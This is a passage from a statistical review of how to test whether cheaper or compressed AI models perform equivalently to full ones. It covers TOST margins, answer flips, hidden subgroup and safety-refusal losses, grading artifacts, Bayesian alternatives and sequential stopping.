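Patodiya tested two compressed models that each fit in a file of about 3 gigabytes. The smaller, lightly compressed model (3 billion parameters, 4-bit) solved 366 tasks, and the larger, heavily compressed one (7 billion parameters, 2-bit) solved 363. The difference was 0.55 points in the smaller model's favor, with a 90% interval from −2.40 to +3.51. The smaller model is therefore non-inferior within 3 points, and it used about half as much energy per solved task. The data do not show equivalence, because the smaller model might be more than 3 points better. On 17% of tasks, one model succeeded and the other failed, so an equivalence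 test with 80% power would need about 1,630 tasks, three times as many as Patodiya had.

Patodiya discloses choosing the 3-point margin after seeing the data. The main verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, but that range is narrow, and a developer who needed a 2-point margin could not rely on all of them. The evidence for non-inferiority at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters is also borderline. After a correction for testing four model sizes, the p-values are 0.051 by one method and 0.041 by another.

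### Image generators with less outside feedback

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) covers models that learn partly by grading the images they make. The researchers tested how far they could cut the grounding signal, which keeps that grading reliable. They compared reduced amounts with full grounding on two image generators, using two measures for each.

The researchers set the margin at a share of the gain from full grounding or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever was larger. With 1/32 of the signal, a method that adjusts when to use grounding was non-inferior on all four measures, and it still passed when they based the margin on the standard errors alone. With 1/64, it passed only if the margin allowed a loss of about 40% of the gain. A simpler method that used a fixed amount of grounding passed at 1/32 but failed at 1/64.

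### Failed tests

Two studies from 2026 show how to tell a real difference from an evaluation that was too small.

*The Organization of Inference* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI workflows on 40 tasks, with an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. The researchers analyzed the data in two ways and estimated losses of 10.0 and 9.6 points. The p-values for equivalence were 0.50 and 0.47, as expected when an estimate is at or near the margin. The 95% intervals included large losses but almost no gains. Although the sample is small, the data point to a real loss, and a larger evaluation would probably not show equivalence.

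In *Stateful CARS* (2026), by contrast, the estimated difference was zero. The researchers tested a method for AI agents that have to follow set policies, using 15 tasks and an equivalence margin of 0.10 in reward, declared in advance. They ran six variants on the same tasks, which gave 90 pairs of runs. Treating these pairs as independent gave an interval from −0.089 to +0.089, which would have shown equivalence. Because the runs shared 15 tasks, the researchers resampled whole tasks instead, and the interval became −0.089 to +0.100, which just reaches the upper equivalence bound.

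The researchers concluded that 15 tasks were too few to establish non-inferiority and that failing to establish it was not evidence of harm. Strictly, the lower end of the combined interval does satisfy a non-inferiority test at 0.10. But their caution seems right, because four of the six variants failed when tested separately, and two variants of the same configuration moved the reward by 0.133 in opposite directions.

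### What makes a result convincing

The strongest equivalence results fall well inside the margin. In the study of shortened probability lists, the margin was more than 300 times the largest difference, so no plausible error in the interval could change the conclusion. In the equalizer study, the upper end of the interval falls only just inside the margin, so the finding of equivalence depends on the statistical model being right.

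A pass also means more if the same evaluation can detect a worse system. The image study found the point at which one method began to fail. On Patodiya's tasks, a 3-bit version of the 3-billion-parameter model solved only 7 of 542, and the 2-bit version of the largest model scored 6.8 points below the 8-bit one. In the listening test, both systems averaged about 3 out of 5. The test included no deliberately poor settings for comparison, so its results don't show whether listeners would have noticed a worse system.

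The most common weakness in these comparisons is the choice of margin. *CoVeR* (2026), which studies how to make fewer calls to a model that checks search results, has one of the better designs. It fixed a 2-point margin before the full run, also reported results for margins of 1 and 1.5 points, and corrected for running six tests. But it justified the 2-point margin partly by the smallest effect the study could detect, which doesn't show how large a difference users would accept.

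*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studies what happens when developers update a model that grades other models. The researchers set no margin in advance. They report the narrowest range that would pass the equivalence test, as Hartman and Hidalgo suggest, and call it an exclusion bound, not a finding of equivalence. For one replication with 33 observations, the range was ±0.43 standard deviations. They call that result inconclusive because effects large enough to matter could fall within that range.

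## What equal average scores can hide

A cheaper system can pass a sound equivalence test and still be a poor substitute for the full one, because the test usually compares only their average scores on a benchmark. Two systems can have the same average but get different questions right, or one can do much worse for some users and slightly better for the rest. Sometimes the benchmark or the grading is too crude to detect a loss in quality.

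### Changed answers that cancel

In the running example, the compressed model lost 64 of the 1,000 items and gained 56. Its score fell by only 0.8 points, although 120 results changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) named such changes in compressed language models "flips". Their flip rate is the same as the discordance rate. They compressed several Llama 2 and Yi chat models in six ways. Accuracy usually stayed within 1 point of the original, while up to 13.6% of results flipped. The flip rate excludes questions that both models got wrong with different answers. Including them would raise the rate on MMLU by 43%.

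A compressed model can gain about as many right answers as it loses, even though it has more ways to go wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to differences in the model's confidence. Compression slightly changes the probability that a model gives each option, so an answer tends to change when the top two options were close, and they are closer on average when the model is wrong. On MMLU, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

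Suppose the original model was right on 60 of every 100 questions. The compressed model then gets 3.0 of those 60 wrong and changes its answer on 5.3 of the other 40. If it picked at random among the three remaining options, a third of those 5.3 would become right, and accuracy would fall by 1.2 percentage points. Dutta and colleagues report that typically more than a third become right, because the remaining options are not equally likely, so the gains offset more of the losses.

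In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, the median discordance rate was 12.0% and the median score difference was 2.2 points, a ratio of about five. The ratio was nearly the same for older community models and newer vendor releases, and Singh concludes that both generations of compression hide changes to the same degree. But the ratio depends heavily on the number of questions, so the factor of five is partly a result of small evaluations. The newer releases' typical score difference of 0.9 points is about what noise alone would produce on 250 questions. On 25,000 questions, the noise would be a tenth as large, and the ratio for two equally good systems would be about 50.

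Singh also found 145 comparisons in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original. In 128 of them, the two still differed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, the compressed model missed 34 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed.

Kübler and colleagues reply that flips occur even when the model is essentially unchanged. Rerunning the same model or moving it to other hardware flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of results. They also compared two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B with nearly equal flip rates. The version with 8-bit working memory flipped 9.0% of results and scored clearly lower than the original, by 0.79 points. The version with 8-bit parameters flipped 8.7% and scored 0.04 points higher than the original, with a 90% interval from about −0.3 to +0.4. A rule that rejected any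 model with more than 5% flips would have rejected both, although the second is easily equivalent to the original within 2 points.

The reply is right about average accuracy, which is all that matters when users' questions resemble the benchmark and every error costs about the same. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may suffice when the use closely matches the benchmark, and call flips "only a warning". Flips matter more in three situations:

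- Someone relies on particular answers. A company that has checked the full system's replies to its 500 most common questions has to check them again if 10% may have changed.
- Losses cost more than gains. A new right answer about film history doesn't make up for a new wrong one about a drug dose.
- The use differs from the benchmark. Changes that cancel on multiple-choice questions may not cancel in long answers.

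As evidence for the last of these, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade conversations from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part prompts. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. However, two compressed versions of the 13B model scored about 0.3 higher than their original, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. Noise that large could also explain much of the drop in the 70B scores, especially since all six versions are compared with a single score for the original.

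A developer who reports flips should therefore also report how many occur when the full system is run again. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only flips in excess of the number caused by changing the software, restarting it or grouping requests differently. Reporting losses and gains separately also helps. Researchers who study retrained models call the losses "negative flips", according to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026).

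### Other measures of agreement

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models get right. If both models score 60%, their correctness agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The paper's main example is Vicuna 7B, which scored 52% on Winogrande both before and after 6-bit compression. Both versions were right on only 29.4% of questions. Each was right on another 22.6% that the other missed, so 45% of results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

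That example is weaker than it looks because Winogrande questions have two options, so 52% accuracy is barely better than guessing. Two models that guessed independently would differ on about half the questions. The high flip rate mostly shows that the original model had little ability on this test to preserve. Rababah and colleagues also convert their highest correctness agreement, 68.2%, into a "decision flip rate" of 31.8%, which mistakenly counts questions that both models got wrong as flips. Their published accuracies imply a flip rate of about 15%.

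*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) defines two standards for a compressed model. A model is task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within the variation produced by random sampling of answers. In practice, it must recover at least 99% of the original's scores on average. The stricter standard, distribution-lossless, compares the probabilities the two models assign to each possible next token (a word or word fragment). The overlap at each position is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If the original gives two tokens 70% and 30% and the compressed model gives them 60% and 40%, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The average overlap must be at least 0.99.

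Unlike a flip rate, the overlap has a fixed reference point, because a model compared with itself scores 1 however randomly it samples. The overlap can also reveal changes that don't show up in benchmark scores. One 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B recovered 99.9% of the original's scores, but its overlap with the original was only 0.954. Even at an overlap of 0.99, if each token had an independent 1% chance of differing, a 200-token answer would come out identical only 13% of the time.

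Neither standard is an equivalence test, because Helcig and colleagues check only whether the estimates meet the thresholds, not whether their confidence intervals do. A task-lossless model can also cost more to run because it writes more tokens. Their task-lossless version of Qwen3 8B wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original on GSM8K, while the distribution-lossless version wrote no more.

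### Losses hidden by an average

The same study includes an ordinary 4-bit version of Qwen3 8B, with these scores:

| Benchmark | Original (%) | 4-bit (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 90.6 | 89.3 | −1.4 |
| GSM8K | 79.2 | 80.7 | +1.6 |
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | 90.8 | 90.2 | −0.5 |
| IFEval, by prompt | 82.4 | 82.3 | −0.2 |
| IFEval, by instruction | 88.1 | 87.8 | −0.4 |
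| MMLU, with written reasoning | 71.2 | 60.0 | −11.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 63.4 | 61.8 | −1.6 |
| Average | 80.8 | 78.9 | −2.0 |

The average loss is 1.96 points, just inside a 2-point margin, but the loss on MMLU is 11.2 points. With a 2-point margin on the average of seven scores, one score can fall by up to 14 points if the others don't change.

Pooling the items has a similar effect, because benchmarks with more items count for more in the total. IFEval, which tests instruction following, supplies 541 of the 25,282 items that Kübler and colleagues used. A model that lost 30 points on IFEval would lose only about 0.6 points overall.

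Averages can also hide losses within one benchmark. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 items in the running example are legal questions. The compressed model lost 64 items and gained 56. If 22 of the lost items and 2 of the gained items were legal questions, the model would be 20 points worse on legal questions and 1.3 points better on everything else, with the same overall loss of 0.8 points.

The direct remedy is to require the cheaper system to pass a separate equivalence test on every benchmark or group. Like the two one-sided tests in TOST, these tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, but requiring the system to pass all of them reduces power. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that chance to 80% requires 97.8% power in each test. With a 2-point margin, a 12% discordance rate and no true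 loss, that takes about 4,650 items per benchmark instead of 2,570.

Few developers have that many items for every group they care about. They can instead choose in advance a few groups where a loss would do real harm, and allow a wider margin for each group than for the overall average. For example, a developer might require equivalence within 2 points overall and no loss above 5 points on either legal or medical questions.

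### Accuracy and safety behavior

An accuracy score doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B lost only 1.7% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and held up best on such questions among the models tested. But its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%, the largest drop of any model.

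*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for this pattern in 51 combinations of model and precision. In nine, a measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved while refusals fell by at least 10 points. The falls ranged from 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ. However, the quality measure is weak. It scores how similar a model's text is to a reference text, and it rose by 8.5 points for the model with the largest fall in refusals, which is hard to believe as a real improvement. All the models tested had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and language models judged the refusals.

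The direction of the change also varies. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, registered the main tests in advance and compared three small chat models with their 4-bit versions. In one test of how easily refusals can be bypassed, compressed Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content 6.2 points more often (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). In a different test, compressed Llama 3.2 3B complied with harmful requests 10.3 points less often. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so the lower compliance isn't clearly a gain in safety. Another 4-bit format did not significantly change either model's behavior, so a developer can't assume that one 4-bit version behaves like another.

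Kaya's study also uses the 8-bit versions as a control for flips. They changed the safety label on 3% to 10% of requests but showed no significant net shift. The 4-bit results stand out because the changes went mostly one way.

Counting changes in only one direction exaggerates the effect of compression. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that, at 3-bit precision, 6% to 21% of the items that had shown no bias at full precision developed stereotyped answers. These items could only stay the same or get worse, so random changes alone would produce some of the stereotyped answers. The study also found that models chose "unknown" 17.4% less often, which is better evidence of a net change.

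### Evaluations that cannot detect a worse system

An equivalence test can find a good system and a bad one equivalent if the benchmark gives them similar scores. This can happen when the benchmark is so easy that almost every system gets full marks, or so hard that they all guess. Assay sensitivity is drug regulators' term for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. A trial without it can make an ineffective drug look equivalent to an effective one.

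The Winogrande results of Rababah and colleagues are an example. Compressing Llama 3.2 3B to 2 bits instead of 8 clearly damaged the model. Its accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, fell from 62.8% to 54.2%, and its perplexity (higher is worse) rose from 10.2 to 17.0. But its Winogrande score only fell from 50.6% to 50.0%. All four models in the study scored between 49.9% and 52.1% on Winogrande at every level of compression, so with enough questions the 2-bit version would count as equivalent to the 8-bit one.

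Kübler and colleagues avoided a similar problem by dropping the MATH benchmark. Their uncompressed 70B model scored close to zero on it because the software misread the model's answers. A compressed version whose answers were misread in the same way would have passed any equivalence test on that benchmark. MATH's 5,000 items would also have made up a fifth of the total, shrinking a loss of 2.4 points on the other items to 1.9 overall.

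A developer can check for assay sensitivity by putting a system known to be worse through the same evaluation. The mixture-of-experts study did the reverse by testing a better router. The most useful control is only slightly worse than the margin allows. If the margin is 2 points, detecting a badly damaged model is weak evidence that the benchmark can detect a loss of 3 points. The control should also have the kind of fault the cheaper system might have.

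*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* shows why the kind of fault matters. In the study, ten professional translators scored Korean translations of English documents. Some translations came from a single system. Others combined output from several systems, so names, terms and levels of formality could change from one passage to the next. The translators saw the full document and scored each segment out of 100.

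The mixed documents scored 1.0 point higher than the coherent ones in the paired comparison, with a 90% interval from 0.04 points lower to 2.05 points higher. The whole interval lies within the 3-point margin, so the scores are equivalent. The translators marked about the same number of errors in both kinds of document, and the two kinds were also equivalent on 14 automatic measures. Yet when three readers saw 102 matched pairs of passages and had to pick the one by a single consistent translator, they chose the coherent passage 87.3% of the time.

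The scores therefore did not reflect an inconsistency that readers could see. They did differ between translation systems, with averages from 78 to 92 on coherent documents. The readers judged which passage was consistent, not which was better, so one could also argue that inconsistency hardly affects quality and the scores are right. The study covers one language pair and one way of making documents incoherent. Even so, a developer who replaced a system that translates whole documents with a cheaper one that works sentence by sentence could lose consistency and still pass an equivalence test on these scores.

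### Scoring choices

Before grading a mathematics answer, the software has to find it in the model's text. A strict setting might accept only a number that follows a set phrase, while a lenient one takes the last number in the text. In a small exploratory study of one uncompressed model, Singh changed this setting and the GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model's output was identical.

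Like random grading errors, a strict setting that misses right answers can shrink a real loss. In Singh's example, if the lenient score is correct, the strict setting finds only 41% of the right answers. If it finds that same share for both systems, a true loss of 4 points appears as 1.6. Strict grading can also record a loss when compression changes only how a model presents its answers, even though the model reasons as well as before. That loss still matters if a customer's own software needs the set phrase too.

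Differences in how each system was run can have similar effects. In the tables of Rababah and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B falls from 81.1% to 64.2% on ARC when compressed to 8 bits, and only slightly further, to 62.8%, at 2 bits. Vicuna rises by 10.5 points at 8 bits. Since 8-bit compression normally changes very little, the researchers probably ran or scored the original models differently. Kübler and colleagues saw a 70B model drop from 57.2% to 17.7% at 4 bits. A spot check in other software found a much smaller loss, which suggested a bug in the program running the model, though a customer using that program would still have received the worse answers.

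The choice of grader can also change the measured difference. Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens, and the language model used as a judge often missed harmful replies that had only just begun. The increase for Qwen2.5 3B was 6.2 points based on the judge's labels and 19.4 based on human labels, though the interval for the human figure was wide, from 6.0 to 33.4.

Developers can prevent some of these errors by fixing the scoring rules in advance and applying them identically to both systems. They should also read the discordant items, which are 120 pairs of answers in the running example. If many of the 64 losses are right answers in an unexpected format, the estimated loss is too large. Developers also need to read a sample of the items scored as wrong for both systems, to find right answers that the software missed for both.

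## Other ways to argue that a difference is negligible

TOST is one way to argue that a difference is negligible, and some statisticians think it is the wrong one. The table shows the results of TOST and several alternatives for the running example, in which the cheaper system scores 0.8 points lower, the discordance rate is 12% and the margin is 2 points.

| Method | Question | 1,000 items | 4,000 items | 16,000 items |
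|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOST p-value | Do the data rule out both a loss and a gain of 2 points? | 0.14 | 0.014 | below 0.001 |
| 90% confidence interval | Which differences do the data not reject? | −2.60 to +1.00 | −1.70 to +0.10 | −1.25 to −0.35 |
| Posterior probability, flat prior | How probable is a true difference within 2 points? | 86% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | How much better does zero fit the data than a 2-point loss? | 1.4 | 3.8 | 208 |
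| Bayes factor, prior standard deviation 5 points | How much better does zero fit than a wide range of differences? | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.26 |
| Bayes factor, prior standard deviation 1 point | How much better does zero fit than a narrow range of differences? | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

With 16,000 items, the first three methods clearly support equivalence, while the Bayes factors favor a real difference. These conclusions are compatible, because a real difference can be smaller than the margin.

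### The interval without a verdict

A developer could report the 90% confidence interval and leave out the test, since readers can compare the interval with the bounds themselves. In an exchange with Senn, Berger warns that the match between a 90% interval and a 5% test is specific to TOST. For other equivalence hypotheses, a test built from a 90% interval can have an error rate above or below 5%.

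The argument for leaving out the verdict is that a cutoff can give nearly identical results opposite verdicts. Suppose that, on 4,000 items, only the full system is right on 261 and only the cheaper one is right on 219. The TOST p-value is 0.041, so the cheaper system passes. With counts of 262 and 218, the p-value is 0.0501 and it fails. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, recommend reading the p-values from a study and its replication as graded evidence, since 0.049 and 0.051 mean nearly the same thing. Tomek and colleagues likewise say that support for equivalence grows as both one-sided p-values fall.

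But someone still has to decide whether to release the cheaper system, and without a threshold fixed in advance, nothing limits how often bad systems are released. Tomek and colleagues accept fixed thresholds for regulatory and preregistered work. A developer can fix the threshold beforehand and still publish the exact p-value and the interval.

### The probability that the difference is small

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the two systems are equivalent, which neither a p-value nor a confidence interval does. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible true differences before the evaluation, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The probability of equivalence is the share of the posterior that lies within a region of practical equivalence, here −2 to +2 points. Analysts commonly declare equivalence if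 the 95% credible interval, which contains the central 95% of the posterior, fits inside the region.

If all differences are assumed equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior), the posterior is a normal distribution centered on −0.8 points, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. On 1,000 items, the probability of a loss of more than 2 points is 13.7% and the probability of a gain of more than 2 is 0.5%, which leaves 86% inside the region. Those two probabilities equal the one-sided p-values in TOST. The 95% credible interval runs from −2.95 to +1.35 on 1,000 items and from −1.87 to +0.27 on 4,000, so only the 4,000-item interval fits inside the region.

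A different prior can change the conclusion. Suppose the developer expects compression to do little harm and uses a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. On the same 1,000 items, the probability of equivalence rises to 98.6%, and the credible interval, from −1.81 to +1.08, now fits within the equivalence margin. But under this prior, the probability of equivalence was already 95% before any testing.

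A narrow prior is reasonable if it comes from many earlier comparisons of similar models, but not if the developer chose it to pass the test. Being able to use those earlier results is an advantage of the Bayesian approach. Halsey (2025) warns in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a badly chosen prior can make the credible interval much too narrow. A developer who uses a narrow prior should also publish the result with a flat prior.

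### Evidence for a difference of exactly zero

A likelihood ratio compares how well two specific values fit the data. On 1,000 items, an observed loss of 0.8 points is 1.4 times as likely if the true difference is zero as if the true loss is 2 points. This is weak evidence by the standard of a proposal Halsey cites, which treats a ratio of 8 as moderately strong and 32 as strong. With the same observed loss on 16,000 items, the ratio is 208, which strongly favors zero over 2 points, even though the ordinary test rejects zero. Both results are possible because the ratio compares only the two values the analyst chose, and a true loss of 0.8 points fits the data better than either.

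A Bayes factor replaces the second value with a whole distribution. It is the number by which the data multiply the odds that the difference is exactly zero. Pawel and colleagues give the formula for a normal prior. If the observed difference is d, its standard error is σ, and the prior is centered on zero with standard deviation s, then

BF = √(1 + s²/σ²) · exp{−½[d²/σ² − d²/(σ² + s²)]}.

For 1,000 items and s = 5, the square root is 4.67 and the exponential is 0.78, so the Bayes factor is 3.6 in favor of zero difference. A value above 3 conventionally counts as moderate or substantial evidence, and one above 10 as strong.

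The prior matters so much because it determines what the alternative predicts. With s = 5, losses or gains of several points are likely under the alternative, so an observed loss of 0.8 counts against it. With s = 1, differences of about this size are typical, and the Bayes factor is only 1.2. With s = 20, which is unrealistically large for compression, the Bayes factor is 14. A developer could therefore report "strong evidence of no difference" from 1,000 items by assuming that any real difference would be very large.

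Even with a sensible prior, this Bayes factor tests for a difference of exactly zero rather than for equivalence, so it treats a true loss of 0.1 points as evidence against the developer's claim. If the observed loss stays at 0.8 points as the number of items grows, the evidence for equivalence gets stronger, but the evidence for zero difference disappears.

A Bayes factor can also compare how well the data support a difference inside the margin with how well they support one outside it. *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* (Kelter, 2021) compares such tests with tests that use a region of practical equivalence. In its simulations, changing the prior moved the error rates and power of the two approaches in opposite directions.

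In the running example with 1,000 items, the narrow prior (s = 1) gives a 98.6% posterior probability of equivalence, but the Bayes factor for a difference inside the margin over one outside it is only 3.3, because the prior already put most of its probability inside the margin. The wider prior (s = 5) gives a lower posterior probability, 87%, but a Bayes factor of 15. A developer who can choose both the prior and the method can therefore make the same data look like weak or strong evidence of equivalence.

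### Fifteen replicated null results

Pawel and colleagues applied both equivalence tests and Bayes factors to the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated published laboratory experiments. The project included 15 effects that the original researchers had treated as null. One of its criteria counted a replication as successful if neither the original study nor the replication found a significant effect.

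| Requirement for both the original study and the replication | Successes out of 15 |
|---|---|
| No significant effect | 11 |
| Equivalence within 0.74 standard deviations | 4 |
| Bayes factor of at least 3 in favor of zero | 1 |

The margin of 0.74 standard deviations was generous, but Pawel and colleagues would have needed a margin of more than 2 standard deviations to get 11 successes from the equivalence test. Most of the 15 results are therefore inconclusive, partly because the project chose its sample sizes to detect the original effects, not to show that they were absent.

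No effect met both of the stricter requirements. The only effect that met the Bayes factor requirement had Bayes factors of 5 and 4.1, but it narrowly failed the equivalence test, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.04. Three effects from one pair of large studies (sample sizes of 514 and 1,153) passed the equivalence test but not the Bayes factor requirement, because the data were inconsistent with an effect of exactly zero but consistent with one within the margin. Pawel and colleagues recommend reporting both methods because they test different hypotheses. The equivalence test is the more useful of the two for evaluating a cheaper system.

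### Tests with more power than TOST

A test at the 5% level is biased if some truly equivalent systems have less than a 5% chance of passing it. Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997), in *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*, point out that TOST is biased and that its power falls to zero as the data get noisier. In the running example, no system can pass with fewer than about 812 items, so below that number, declaring systems equivalent at random 5% of the time would have the same 5% error rate and more power.

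Brown and colleagues constructed an unbiased test that passes every result TOST passes, as well as some noisier ones, and keeps the error rate at 5%. In one of their calculations, with 19 degrees of freedom and a standard error of 0.55 times the margin, it almost doubled the chance that two equal products would pass, compared with TOST.

The 1,000-item evaluation has the same ratio of standard error to margin. With that many items, the standard error is known almost exactly, and the most powerful 5% test would pass any observed difference within 0.35 points, compared with 0.20 for TOST. This would raise the chance that an equally good system passes from 14% to 25%. The observed loss of 0.8 points fails both tests. Brown and colleagues found that the gain over TOST is negligible once the standard error is below 0.4 times the margin, which would take about 1,900 items here.

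The objection to these tests is that they gain power by declaring equivalence on data that can't support it. *The Emperor's New Tests* (Perlman and Wu, 1999) gives an invented example in which such a test declares equivalence because the estimated difference is zero, although the bounds are −1 and +1 and the estimated variance is 10 billion. A milder version of the problem can occur on a benchmark. With 500 items, the most powerful test would pass a system that scored within about 0.2 points of the original, even though the 90% interval extends about 2.5 points each way.

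Brown and colleagues had already heard this criticism at a conference in 1993. They looked for a fundamental argument against such tests, using likelihood and Bayesian approaches among others, but found none. They offered two modified versions that are still more powerful than TOST. One never declares equivalence when the estimate lies outside the bounds, and with the other, extra noise can't turn a failure into a pass.

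Perlman and Wu call such repairs "mathematical acrobatics" and say that the remedy for noisy data is more observations. Berger, who helped develop another of the more powerful tests, replies that this objection rests on intuition, since the tests keep to their stated error rate. Senn says it would be logical to accept equivalence with an estimate outside the bounds if the decision-maker already strongly believed in equivalence and could run only one tiny, almost free study, though he can think of no realistic example.

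For benchmarks, Perlman and Wu's advice is better, because the new tests help only when the evaluation is too small, and a developer can usually add items. Adding training runs costs far more, so the new tests are more tempting there. But at the 5% level, the unbiased test needs at least 5 degrees of freedom, or six paired runs, and a customer would still learn little about the size of the loss from a pass based on very noisy runs.

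### Weighing the costs directly

Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argues that accepting or rejecting a product is a decision, so the analysis should include the consequences of each mistake. The decision-maker specifies the loss from accepting the product at each possible true difference, averages these losses over the posterior distribution, and accepts the product if the average is negative (a net gain).

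When the data are fairly precise, TOST gives nearly the same decisions as a rule in which the penalty for a wrong decision jumps at the bounds. A true loss of 1.99 points would count as completely acceptable and one of 2.01 as a disaster. Lindley considers that unrealistic and tries a smooth penalty curve instead, in which accepting a wildly different product is 19 times as bad as rejecting an identical one. With a flat prior and 1,000 items, an observed loss of up to 1.7 points would be acceptable under this curve, compared with only 0.2 under TOST. Lindley thinks the smooth curve probably gives uncertainty too little weight and TOST gives it too much, and would prefer something in between.

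The decision is even simpler when costs rise in proportion to errors, because only the posterior mean matters. In the earlier example, the cheaper system saves 0.4 cents a query and each wrong answer costs 20 cents. With an estimated accuracy loss of 0.8 percentage points, the expected net saving is 0.4 − 20 × 0.008 = 0.24 cents a query. A developer who pays for the errors could sensibly switch after 1,000 items, even though the equivalence test is inconclusive.

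That decision would not justify telling customers that the systems are equivalent. Lindley notes that producers worry about good products being rejected and regulators worry about bad ones being accepted, so the two may specify different costs. TOST suits a public claim better because its error rate doesn't depend on the seller's prior or view of the costs.

### Stopping as soon as the test passes

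Running a model on thousands of items costs money, so a developer may want to test repeatedly and stop at the first pass. This raises the chance of a false pass in both non-inferiority and equivalence tests. Suppose the cheaper system is truly 2 points worse, and the developer runs a non-inferiority test after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 items. Each test alone has a 5% chance of a false pass, but the chance that at least one of the four passes is about 12%. With ten equally spaced tests, it is about 17%. A developer who kept adding items indefinitely would be certain to pass eventually, because random variation would push the z-score above 1.645.

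If the developer fixes the number of tests in advance, a higher threshold can keep the overall error rate at 5%. With four equally spaced tests, each needs a z-score of about 2.07 instead of 1.645. The running example still passes at 4,000 items, with a z-score of 2.19. Stopping early because the cheaper system looks bad needs no correction, since it can't cause a false pass.

Other methods, such as confidence sequences, stay valid however often the developer checks the results. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each test item, with a stated probability that every interval in the sequence contains the true difference. The developer can stop testing as soon as an interval fits inside the equivalence bounds.

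Confidence sequences give wider intervals than a single test planned in advance. In one standard version, tuned to be narrowest at 4,000 items, the 90% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way. With that many items, it would run from −2.3 to +0.7 points, so the cheaper system would not yet pass. If the observed loss stayed at 0.8 points, the system would pass at about 6,400 items, compared with about 2,250 for the single planned test. Confidence sequences are therefore most useful when the number of items can't be fixed beforehand, such as when a developer compares two systems on live traffic.

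Kelter lists avoiding this problem as an advantage of Bayesian methods, since the posterior depends on the data and the prior but not on why the researcher stopped. That is true, but it does not protect customers from false passes. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of a loss beyond 2 points equals the one-sided p-value. So a developer who tests up to four times, stopping when that probability first falls below 5%, will pass a system that is exactly 2 points worse about 12% of the time, the same rate as with the ordinary test.
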